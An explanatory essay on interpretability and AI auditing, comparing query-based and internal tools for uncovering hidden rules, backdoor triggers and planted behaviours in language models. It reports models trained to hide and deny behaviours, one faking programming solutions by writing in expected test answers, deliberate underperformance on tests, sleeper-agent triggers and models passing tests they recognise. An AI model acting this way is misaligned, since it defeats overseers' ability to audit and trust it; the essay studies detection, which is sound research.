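Some questions about a network can't be answered from its behaviour alone. A study by He and colleagues describes two networks with identical responses, one containing a loop and the other a simple chain. At the delay they consider, no number of experiments that set the input and read the output could tell the two apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

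This matters to people who worry that an AI system might behave well for bad reasons. Sengupta and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can miss a model that appears to share its developers' aims during training but pursues others once in use. They want developers to design models to be interpretable, as well as use interpretability to diagnose finished ones. They concede that mechanistic work is laborious and doesn't yet scale well to the largest models. All three work at AryaXAI, and their paper promotes DL-Backtrace, an explanation method whose lead author was Sankarapu.

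In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) share the worry about hidden aims, but they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for detecting the failures that behavioural tests miss.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. It holds that a large neural network is a complex system that we should study at a higher level, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave almost everything out. It is likely to leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the danger is.

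The argument about size is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. Yavuz changed 12 neurons, a tiny part of the network, and this had the predicted effect on most of the questions he tested. But changing the same neurons had much less effect on other questions of the same kind, which supports the commentary's point about exceptions.

The commentary also cites past failures in the field. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers said they were giving SAEs a lower priority after SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The commentary also lists saliency maps as a failure, although most researchers would class them as feature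 attribution.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same criticism of SAEs and feature attribution. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. On this view, researchers can't tell whether a method has failed, because they haven't said what would count as success. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

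The AI Frontiers commentary's preferred alternative is representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The writer has worked on this method and so has a stake in it. Representation engineering still requires white-box access because, like an SAE, it uses the network's activations. The writer therefore disagrees with mechanistic researchers about how finely to divide a network up, not about whether to look inside.

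## A controlled comparison: predicting language models with and without internal access

Comparing the effects of access and format is hard when one study tests LIME on loan data and another tests sparse autoencoders on a language model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) kept the models and the measure of success the same and changed only what a reader could see. The reader had to predict a model's answers to new inputs. In some runs it saw only the model's answers to ten queries, and in others it also saw the output of a tool that uses the model's internals.

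### Hidden rules in 720 models

Zhong and colleagues took 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and fine-tuned (further trained) each one to answer yes or no according to its own hidden rule. The questions are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request violates a policy. Every input describes ten named fields in plain English. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price.

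Each rule is a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the ten fields. A tree of depth d tests the same d fields on every path, so it has 2ᵈ leaves, each labeled yes or no. Each copy learned from 100,000 examples, and Zhong and colleagues kept it only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of a separate set of inputs.

They trained 20 copies for each combination of scenario, depth and explanation condition. There were three explanation conditions:

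- No explanation: the model learned only to answer.
- Faithful: the model also learned to give a short reason taken from its true rule, such as "because logging = Off".
- Unfaithful: the model learned to give the right answer with a reason taken from a second tree, which used entirely different fields.

To ask for a reason, the researchers started the model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", and let it continue.

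These conditions guard against a common mistake. An auditor who has both an internal tool and a chat window may find a hidden rule just by asking the model, and then credit the tool. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. They controlled whether asking works so that they could measure what the tools add when asking fails.

### From tool output to predictions

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers and wrote a rule in words. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. In most runs, GPT-5.1 also received the output of one tool, computed on the same ten inputs.

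The gradient tool starts from the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", written Δ. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers e, so the tool computes

sₜ = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

for each token t and adds up the scores of the tokens that belong to each field. The result is one number per field. It has no sign, so it shows how sensitive the answer is to a field but not which values favour a yes. Gradients are useless for a real decision tree, but they can be informative here because a neural network that imitates a tree changes more smoothly.

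Relevance patching, or RelP, also works backwards from the answer and gives one number per field. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a quick way to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. It replaces some ordinary derivatives with rules from the LRP family of methods, and some methods in that family failed the randomization test for saliency maps.

The other tools report something richer than scores for the input. One lists the most relevant sparse autoencoder units with their labels, and another gives a traced circuit. The logit lens applies the model's final step to its intermediate layers to show which words the model would predict at each one.

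In one example, the model answers yes to any used car. For a used BMW, RelP scored the car's condition at 7.85, its price at 6.82 and its colour at 0.91. The logit lens on a late layer showed "yes", which the reader already knew. The autoencoder's top units in the last layer had labels such as "scientific terminology and references". The model had not been trained to explain itself and added nothing after "yes, because".

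### Which information helped

The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of new answers that each method predicted correctly. The last column gives F1, which is high only if the rule that GPT-5.1 wrote includes most of the right fields and few wrong ones.

| Added to the ten queries | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | Right fields (F1, no explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
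| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

(Each condition uses different models, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.)

When models gave no explanation, RelP added 4.7 points and the gradient added 2.9. Autoencoder units and the logit lens added nothing, and circuit tracing made predictions slightly worse. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side, so small differences between methods mean little. But RelP came first in all three scenarios, and the two gradient-based methods beat queries alone in every column.

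Internal access therefore helped only when the tool reported per-feature scores. The tools with richer outputs had the same access but did no better than having no tool, which is evidence against the view that the format is the main problem.

The faithful condition supports that view more. Predictions based on the models' own reasons were the most accurate in the table, even without internal access, and those reasons name thresholds as well as fields. But these models had learned to state their true rule, which an auditor can't assume of the model being audited. In the unfaithful condition, asking the models for their reasons led to worse predictions than ignoring those reasons.

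### What internal access can add to queries

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let D be the queries and answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. For an ideal reader, who makes the best possible use of everything available,

accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X.

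The proof starts with an ideal reader who thinks the answer is yes with probability p. This reader's chance of predicting the answer correctly is ½ + |p − ½|. The tool's output changes p to q, which can raise that chance by at most |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average size of this change to the square root of half the information.

A little information is enough to permit a useful gain. The formula requires I to be at least 2 × 0.047², or about 0.004, for a gain of 4.7 points, whereas the answer to a fair yes-or-no question carries 0.69 in the same units. So the formula mainly matters when I is close to zero. That happens if the tool's output is irrelevant or if the queries have already settled how the model will answer, leaving no uncertainty for the tool to reduce.

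In the two conditions where asking didn't work, RelP's lead over queries alone was about ten points with three queries, but 4.7 and 3.7 points with ten. The gaps narrowed further as the number of queries rose towards 50. For predicting behaviour, access to the internals therefore mostly made up for a shortage of queries, as gradients do for LIME and SHAP.

Another comparison used no internals and no language model. A program generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten known answers, and predicted the answer for each new input by a vote of the remaining trees. It was right 77.1% of the time when models gave no explanation, close to the gradient's 77.9%. In the unfaithful condition it reached 78.5%, almost the same as RelP. The program had a big advantage because it was built on the fact that the rule was a tree, and an auditor would rarely know anything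 so specific. But the result shows that knowing what kind of function the model computes can help about as much as seeing inside it, which agrees with Günther and colleagues' results on when explanations are informative.

The ten queries were also weaker than ordinary black-box access, since the reader couldn't choose them. Someone who can choose inputs could change the used BMW to a new one and see whether the answer changes. For a number such as the price, five well-chosen queries can narrow the range containing a single threshold by a factor of 32. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for better ways to use the tools, it proposed changing field values like this, and they told it this was against the rules. They list letting the reader choose its queries as a next step. Until someone tries it, we don't know how much of RelP's advantage would remain.

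### Why the right fields were not enough

The next table compares queries alone with queries plus RelP when models gave no explanation.

| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, queries only | Accuracy with RelP | Field F1, queries only | Field F1 with RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |

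With four fields, RelP raised F1 by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. A simple method that copied the answer of the most similar known input was right more often (59.0%) than GPT-5.1 with queries alone.

Part of the reason is that the scores don't show thresholds. One of the car models used only fuel economy. The score for fuel economy averaged 20.7 over ten queries, and the next field averaged 9.8, so it was easy to see which field mattered. But the reader had to infer the threshold from the model's answers to the queries. These were yes for cars with up to 30 miles per gallon and no for cars with 35 or more, so the threshold could be anywhere in between. The reader settled on 32 and got 97% of the new answers right. A gap this small hardly matters with one field, but a tree with four fields has 15 tests, each of which can have its own threshold.

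Ten queries also leave much of a deep tree unexplored. A tree with four fields has 16 leaves, and if they are equally likely, ten random inputs reach about half of them. Someone who knew every field and threshold but had seen only those ten answers would have to guess at the other leaves, and would be right about 74% of the time overall. Pointwise explanations have the same problem, because each tool explained the same ten inputs, and even a faithful reason describes only the path that one input took through the tree.

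The reader, GPT-5.1, also caused some of the errors. One model used a car's drivetrain, horsepower and colour. Those three fields had the highest average scores, at 14.2, 12.4 and 7.7, with the year next at 6.3. GPT-5.1 nevertheless wrote a rule that used only the drivetrain and colour, and was right 75% of the time. Its instructions were to start with a simple rule and add to it only if necessary.

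Both examples come from the final pipeline, which Claude Code developed over about 25 hours and 78 versions. One of the most useful additions was a program that searched the highest-scoring fields for thresholds that fitted the ten answers. On the car models, the final version reached 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. Claude Code also tried sparse autoencoder units, attention weights and hidden states, but discarded them all.

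### Decision or description

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know why most of the internal tools didn't help. They took the 80 car models without explanations and reduced each tool's output to one score per field, for the five fields with two possible values. For the autoencoders, they added up the activity of all units whose labels mention the field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field was scored, which value it had and whether the rule used it.

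| Tool | Which field | Which value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder, most active units | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Autoencoder, active but generally rare units | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, units ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

RelP's average score for colour was 1.8 in models that ignored colour and 10.0 in models that used it. By contrast, one version of the autoencoder tool counted about 110 mentions of a car's condition when the rule ignored it and 123 when the rule used it. It counted no mentions of colour in either case. Readers can learn from these counts that the text describes a car's condition, but they could already see that by reading it.

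The same pattern holds across all ten fields. If we pick one case in which the rule uses a field and one in which it doesn't, RelP gives the first case a higher score 90% of the time, and the gradient does so 85% of the time. The autoencoder tools do so about half the time, no better than chance.

An accurate label doesn't show that a unit in *Pando* plays any part in the decision, just as it didn't for the units that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. The information was available from the same model with the same access, but even the tool in the last row of the table, which used gradients to choose its units, lost it by presenting it as a list of labelled units.

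The analysis doesn't establish that the units themselves lack the information. It counts words in labels, so it misses units that matter but have unhelpful labels. Google's researchers had also trained the autoencoders on Gemma before anyone taught it a hidden rule. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the fine-tuning to keep the activations closer to the autoencoders' training data, but this didn't help much.

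The tools also differed in how easy their output was to read. GPT-5.1 received the RelP and gradient scores with an average for each field and a note that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule. The autoencoder tool gave it around 20 units for each of 26 layers for every query, and the output of circuit tracing could fill 200,000 tokens. A different reader might have found more information in these outputs.

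The design also suits per-feature scores because the rules consist of tests on named fields, so a list of important fields is half the answer. Such a list would be much less useful if the decision depended on the tone of a letter or on whether two paragraphs contradicted each other. The rules were also planted in a small model by brief fine-tuning, and the internal workings behind a large model's ordinary behaviour may be quite different. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. That is reasonable, but a tool made for abstract concepts could be poor at finding a threshold on a car's price and still work well for other purposes.

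### Auditors with different tools

In other studies, an investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model, which is closer to a real audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

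With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% and did not use the model's internals. They had a second language model write many varied prompts, such as raw text for the model to continue, and showed the investigator all the results. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so the gain came from asking more and better questions with the same access.

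Five tools that read or changed the model's activations gave mixed results. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, it stayed at about 34%. On the versions trained most strongly against confessing, the investigator scored about four percentage points lower with the internal tools than with chat alone.

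Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator could fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder picked out units for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the autoencoder raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the prompt-writing tools raised it to 15.

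None of these internal tools scored the words of the input, so *AuditBench* doesn't test the one kind of tool that helped in *Pando*. The investigator could also keep asking questions until it had written 25,000 tokens, and *Pando* suggests that internal access matters least when many queries are available.

Studies with human auditors are harder to interpret. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough. This is some of the better evidence that querying a model can be insufficient. But the study had only one team and ten models, and the team got its promising results with autoencoders and probes after the game, when it already knew the answers. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to be able to fine-tune a model and see its training data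 and documentation, but neither *Pando* nor *AuditBench* measures what those would add.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviour may make internal tools look better than they are, because fine-tuning can leave traces unrelated to the model's input. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but doesn't appear in the conversation.

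In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied ordinary mistakes and oddities. In one case, a user showed Gemma-3-27B code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names had misled the model, which made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts after an AI investigator renamed them a and b.

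The comparison used 1,294 claims about Gemma, half of them true, each stating that a particular edit would substantially change a particular behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and one tool for inspecting Gemma's internals. One tool listed autoencoder units, another described activations in words, and a third answered questions about the activations.

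None of the tools helped. With them, the chance that a true claim received a higher probability than a false one changed by between −0.012 and +0.004. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for predictors from OpenAI and Google.

The tools' descriptions usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, descriptions from the tool that puts activations into words included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. In *Pando*, too, most tools reflected what the input was about rather than what decided the answer. Karvonen and colleagues, who didn't test gradients, suggest that activations may not contain the causal relationship, or that current tools may fail to extract it.

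They also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. They trained Qwen3-8B and a similar-sized Llama model on the results of such experiments, some about the model being trained and some about the other model. Given the same training, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

Anyone who can query the model could settle all of these claims by making the edit, so the test is useful mainly as a guide to questions that no edit can answer. One is whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. Auditors most need internal tools for such questions, and they have no independent way to check the answers.

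## What the record says about safety tools that do not depend on architecture

An auditor can use an internal tool only if one exists that fits the model. The models in *Pando* and *AuditBench* were transformers, as are most current language models, but future models may not be. LIME was designed to avoid this problem, and tools like it are called architecture-agnostic. That label is too coarse, because almost every tool assumes something about the model.

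### What each tool assumes

The table sorts tools, including steering vectors and the tuned lens, by what they need from a model. A steering vector is a pattern that a user adds to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens with a fitted correction for each layer.

| What the tool needs | Tools | Work to repeat for each new model |
|---|---|---|
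| Inputs that a user can choose and outputs that a user can read | Behavioural tests, LIME, Kernel SHAP | None, if inputs and outputs keep the same form |
| Outputs that change smoothly with the inputs | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | None |
| Activations that a user can read or change | Probes, steering vectors | Fit the probe or vector again |
| Layers that each add an update to a running total | Logit lens, tuned lens | Fit the tuned lens again |
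| A particular component | Guided Backpropagation (ReLU units), TreeExplainer (decision trees) | None, but other components need new rules |
| A dictionary of units trained on that model | Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing | Train a new dictionary, perhaps of a new kind |

Even the tools in the first row depend on the form of the model's inputs or outputs. Cen and Alur write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a query-only audit still works if the architecture changes, as long as the types of input and output stay the same. A test of a hiring model's scores would work on a decision tree or a transformer, but not on a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each candidate. LIME and Kernel SHAP also need inputs with parts that a user can remove or replace.

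### Moving internal tools to other architectures

A transformer can look back at all the earlier words when it processes a new one. Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV instead carry forward a fixed-size summary of those words. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability tools built for transformers on these recurrent models, and most of the tools worked.

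Steering had a somewhat weaker effect in a Mamba model, where it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. The tuned lens worked on both recurrent designs because their layers, like a transformer's, add updates to a running total. But in Mamba's earliest layers it returned the input words instead of a prediction, because Mamba uses the same matrix to read words in and to write them out.

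For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They fitted probes only on prompts with "Alice", for which the model answered truthfully. On hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt, these probes typically still ranked a true answer above a false one more than 70% of the time. This is encouraging for detecting when a model gives a false answer while encoding the true one. But only the methods carried over between models, and the researchers had to fit every vector, lens and probe again for each one.

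Sparse autoencoders have been harder to adapt to recurrent models. Some of these models update their memory with a rank-one matrix, a grid of numbers in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The units of an ordinary autoencoder are single lists of numbers, so they can't replace such an update. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) designed units with the right shape and tested them in a small Qwen model with a recurrent memory called Gated DeltaNet. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, replacing the model's own update with a learned unit changed the next-word prediction less than deleting the update did. The figure was 88.1% in a Mamba-2 model.

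Doing better than deletion is a weak test, and the method didn't always pass it. With the same training recipe, replacement did no better than chance in a larger Qwen model. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds also had fewer than 1% of their units in common. Someone who relied on a particular unit as a warning sign might not find it again after retraining the autoencoder, let alone after changing the model.

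A change in how a model generates text can cause problems for safety tools even if the model's components stay the same. Diffusion language models, which may still use transformer layers, start with masked words and fill them in over many steps. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two of these models and found that the usual method was "not plug-and-play". They had to choose whether to train on masked or unmasked positions, and they had to reapply steering at every step. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that these models' activations vary with the share of words that are masked, so its autoencoders needed training data from the whole range of masking levels.

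Wang and colleagues got interpretable units from autoencoders trained on diffusion models, and steering often worked better than in ordinary language models. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction normally makes a model's predictions worse, and researchers use the size of the drop to judge how much the autoencoder has missed. In the early layers of a diffusion model, the replacement sometimes improved the predictions, so this check may not carry over to diffusion models even if the autoencoder does.

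New architectures also start without the tools that researchers have built and shared for older ones. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares a small transformer with a small Mamba model. The transformer had a public autoencoder, but Mamba's middle layers had no robust one, so the researchers trained their own. Theirs had 12,288 units and the transformer's had 32,768, which makes it hard to tell whether differences in the results came from the models or the autoencoders.

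Many language models already in use have mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each word to a few of many small networks, called experts. Barez and colleagues explain that changing an activation in one of these layers may change which experts later layers choose. A researcher then can't easily separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the rerouting. Barez and colleagues also warn that internal tools can fail silently. A steering vector can stop working without producing an error message, and a monitor based on autoencoder units may miss what it should detect.

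### From LIME and SHAP to every input-output tool

If internal tools need so much rebuilding, the tools in the first row of the table become more attractive, unless the failures of LIME and SHAP discredit them all. Casper and colleagues count unreliable black-box explanations among their reasons for wanting more access. Their criticism extends to every input-output tool only if LIME and SHAP fail because of something all such tools share, and the only thing they all share is their level of access to the model.

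Limited access to the model doesn't explain most of the failures in the earlier sections. Integrated Gradients has white-box access, yet it can mislead in the same way as exact SHAP scores, and full access doesn't settle which baseline to use.

The criticism does extend to any complete and linear score that people read as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, to tools that draw conclusions about real cases from unrealistic inputs, and to explanations of a single input that don't give the range over which they hold.

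The objection to per-feature scores doesn't apply to querying a model repeatedly to answer a defined question, estimating how often it makes some error on realistic inputs, or searching for inputs that cause a specified failure. A successful search produces an example that anyone can check by running the model again, without interpreting a score.

A tool can avoid every fault of LIME and SHAP and still be inadequate for safety. The best argument against relying on queries is not about explanations.

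### A trigger that random queries almost never find

Suppose a model behaves well unless twenty yes-or-no features of its input match a secret pattern. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns. If they are equally likely, the chance that 1,000 random queries include the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/2²⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00095

or about 0.1%. The auditor would need about 727,000 queries for an even chance of finding the trigger and 3.1 million for a 95% chance.

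Choosing queries more cleverly helps only if partial matches change the model's output. If the output moved slightly with each matching feature, an auditor could find a twenty-feature pattern in 21 queries by changing one feature at a time. If the output changes only when all twenty match, each failed query rules out only one pattern. With forty features there are about a trillion patterns, too many to try.

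Rare behaviour can still do harm. A service that handled ten million requests a day would receive this trigger about ten times a day if the patterns were equally common, and someone who knew the pattern could use it at will. Running more tests also wouldn't expose a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

White-box access could help a great deal here. Suppose one unit in the network computes ReLU(m − 19), where m is the number of matching features. It outputs 1 if all twenty match and 0 otherwise. Its weights are +1 for each feature that must be on and −1 for each that must be off, so anyone who read them would know the trigger without querying the model.

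Gradients at random inputs would not help, as with the model that is flat except for one small bump. The advantage comes from reading the weights, but no real network with billions of weights is organized this simply.

Barez and colleagues cite more realistic evidence from sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. Standard behavioural tests missed the misbehaviour, but other researchers could detect it from the models' activations. This could allow a monitor to raise an alarm when the trigger appears. It doesn't show that an auditor could find the trigger beforehand, because the model has to receive an input before anyone can inspect the activations it causes.

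Internal analysis can also miss mechanisms. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. Many tools study a simplified copy of the network, which may lack a mechanism that the original has. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to report exactly what they searched, for example the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of claiming that no such mechanism exists.

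### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues generalize the argument about rare triggers. They write that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Queries can show that a failure exists, but understanding the system's computation could provide evidence that it doesn't.

They want white-box access partly because it allows better attacks, meaning searches for inputs that make a model fail. An auditor with gradients can see which small changes bring the model closer to failure. An auditor can also alter the activations directly, which is called a latent-space attack. In the example above, setting the hidden unit to 1 would reveal the bad behaviour even if nobody knew the trigger. But an auditor might produce activations that no real input could cause, and so report a failure that would never happen.

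Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can almost entirely undo that training. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore check whether a dangerous ability is still there. This matters especially for models whose weights the public can download.

Casper and colleagues also give an example of evidence that a failure is absent. If an auditor worries that a chat model will tailor its answers to the user's politics, queries can only supply cases in which it didn't. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. But a capable model will usually represent what the user has just told it, and a classifier that finds this information doesn't show that the model uses it. The method gives reassurance only when the classifier fails, and even then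 a better one might have succeeded.

Cen and Alur start from what an auditor wants to establish and treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor begins with a presumption and looks for enough evidence to reject it. One of their examples is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. With 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from each of two groups, the estimated gap in selection rates will be within about 4.4 percentage points of the true gap 95% of the time. That holds whatever the model's architecture, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access here.

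Their framework also includes worst-case requirements, such as a limit on how harmful a model's output can be for any input in some set. The same 1,000 queries are much less useful for checking these requirements. A trigger present in one input in a million would hardly change the hiring rates, but it could cause an output that exceeds the limit.

If the auditor presumes that the model complies, a search that finds nothing leaves that presumption in place. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the developer has to supply the evidence, and has a reason to offer more access when queries can't settle the question. Cen and Alur note that the New York rules call for statistically significant audits without specifying which presumption applies. The choice affects who bears the burden of proof, because a significance test can reject its starting presumption but never confirm it.

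In their reply to Casper and colleagues, Cen and Alur agree that broader access allows deeper audits. They focus on black-box access because companies guard their models closely and wider access raises privacy concerns, and they call it a minimum that auditors can supplement. They also accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or how to fix a fault. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which promoted posts that made people angry. An earlier look at the formula might have led the company to question it.

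Casper and colleagues published before Cen and Alur but address the same worry about secrecy. Developers, they suggest, could let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or invite them to work on site under confidentiality agreements. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence.

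They concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, particularly on language models, and that white-box access is "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Queries are enough to support a claim about a rate on a known population, but not to rule out a rare failure. White-box access provides other ways to look for such failures, but current tools can't rule them out in a large model either.

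### Choosing a tool before the architecture is known

Someone who has to choose now faces a trade-off between portability, coverage of rare behaviour and whether the output answers the question.

| Tool | Would it run on an unknown architecture? | Could it find a one-in-a-million trigger? | What question does it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Yes, if inputs have removable parts | Almost never | How a local linear fit or a Shapley rule divides up one prediction |
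| Direct test or estimated rate | Yes | Only if someone knows where to look | The one the user asked |
| Search guided by gradients | If the model has useful gradients | Sometimes, if the output gives hints | Whether some input causes a specified failure |
| Probe | After refitting | It might detect one in use | Whether the activations encode a chosen concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | After training a new dictionary, perhaps of a new kind | Nobody has shown that it reliably can | Which units are active, with labels that may not bear on the decision |

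LIME and Kernel SHAP offer little advantage over direct tests when the user already has a question, since direct tests are just as portable, but they may still suggest questions. Gradients are a reasonable second choice for models that have them, and they were among the few internal tools that helped in *Pando*. Autoencoders are the riskiest to commit to in advance. Barez and colleagues report that training a related kind of dictionary for a nine-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU hours, and a new design could require repeating that work.

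Direct tests are therefore the safest tools to prepare early, as long as nobody treats passing them as proof that the model has no rare failures. Access for the other tools can also be arranged early. A contract or law could give auditors the right to read a model's weights and activations and to fine-tune it, without naming any architecture or tool. The auditors could then decide which internal tools to build once they knew the model's architecture.
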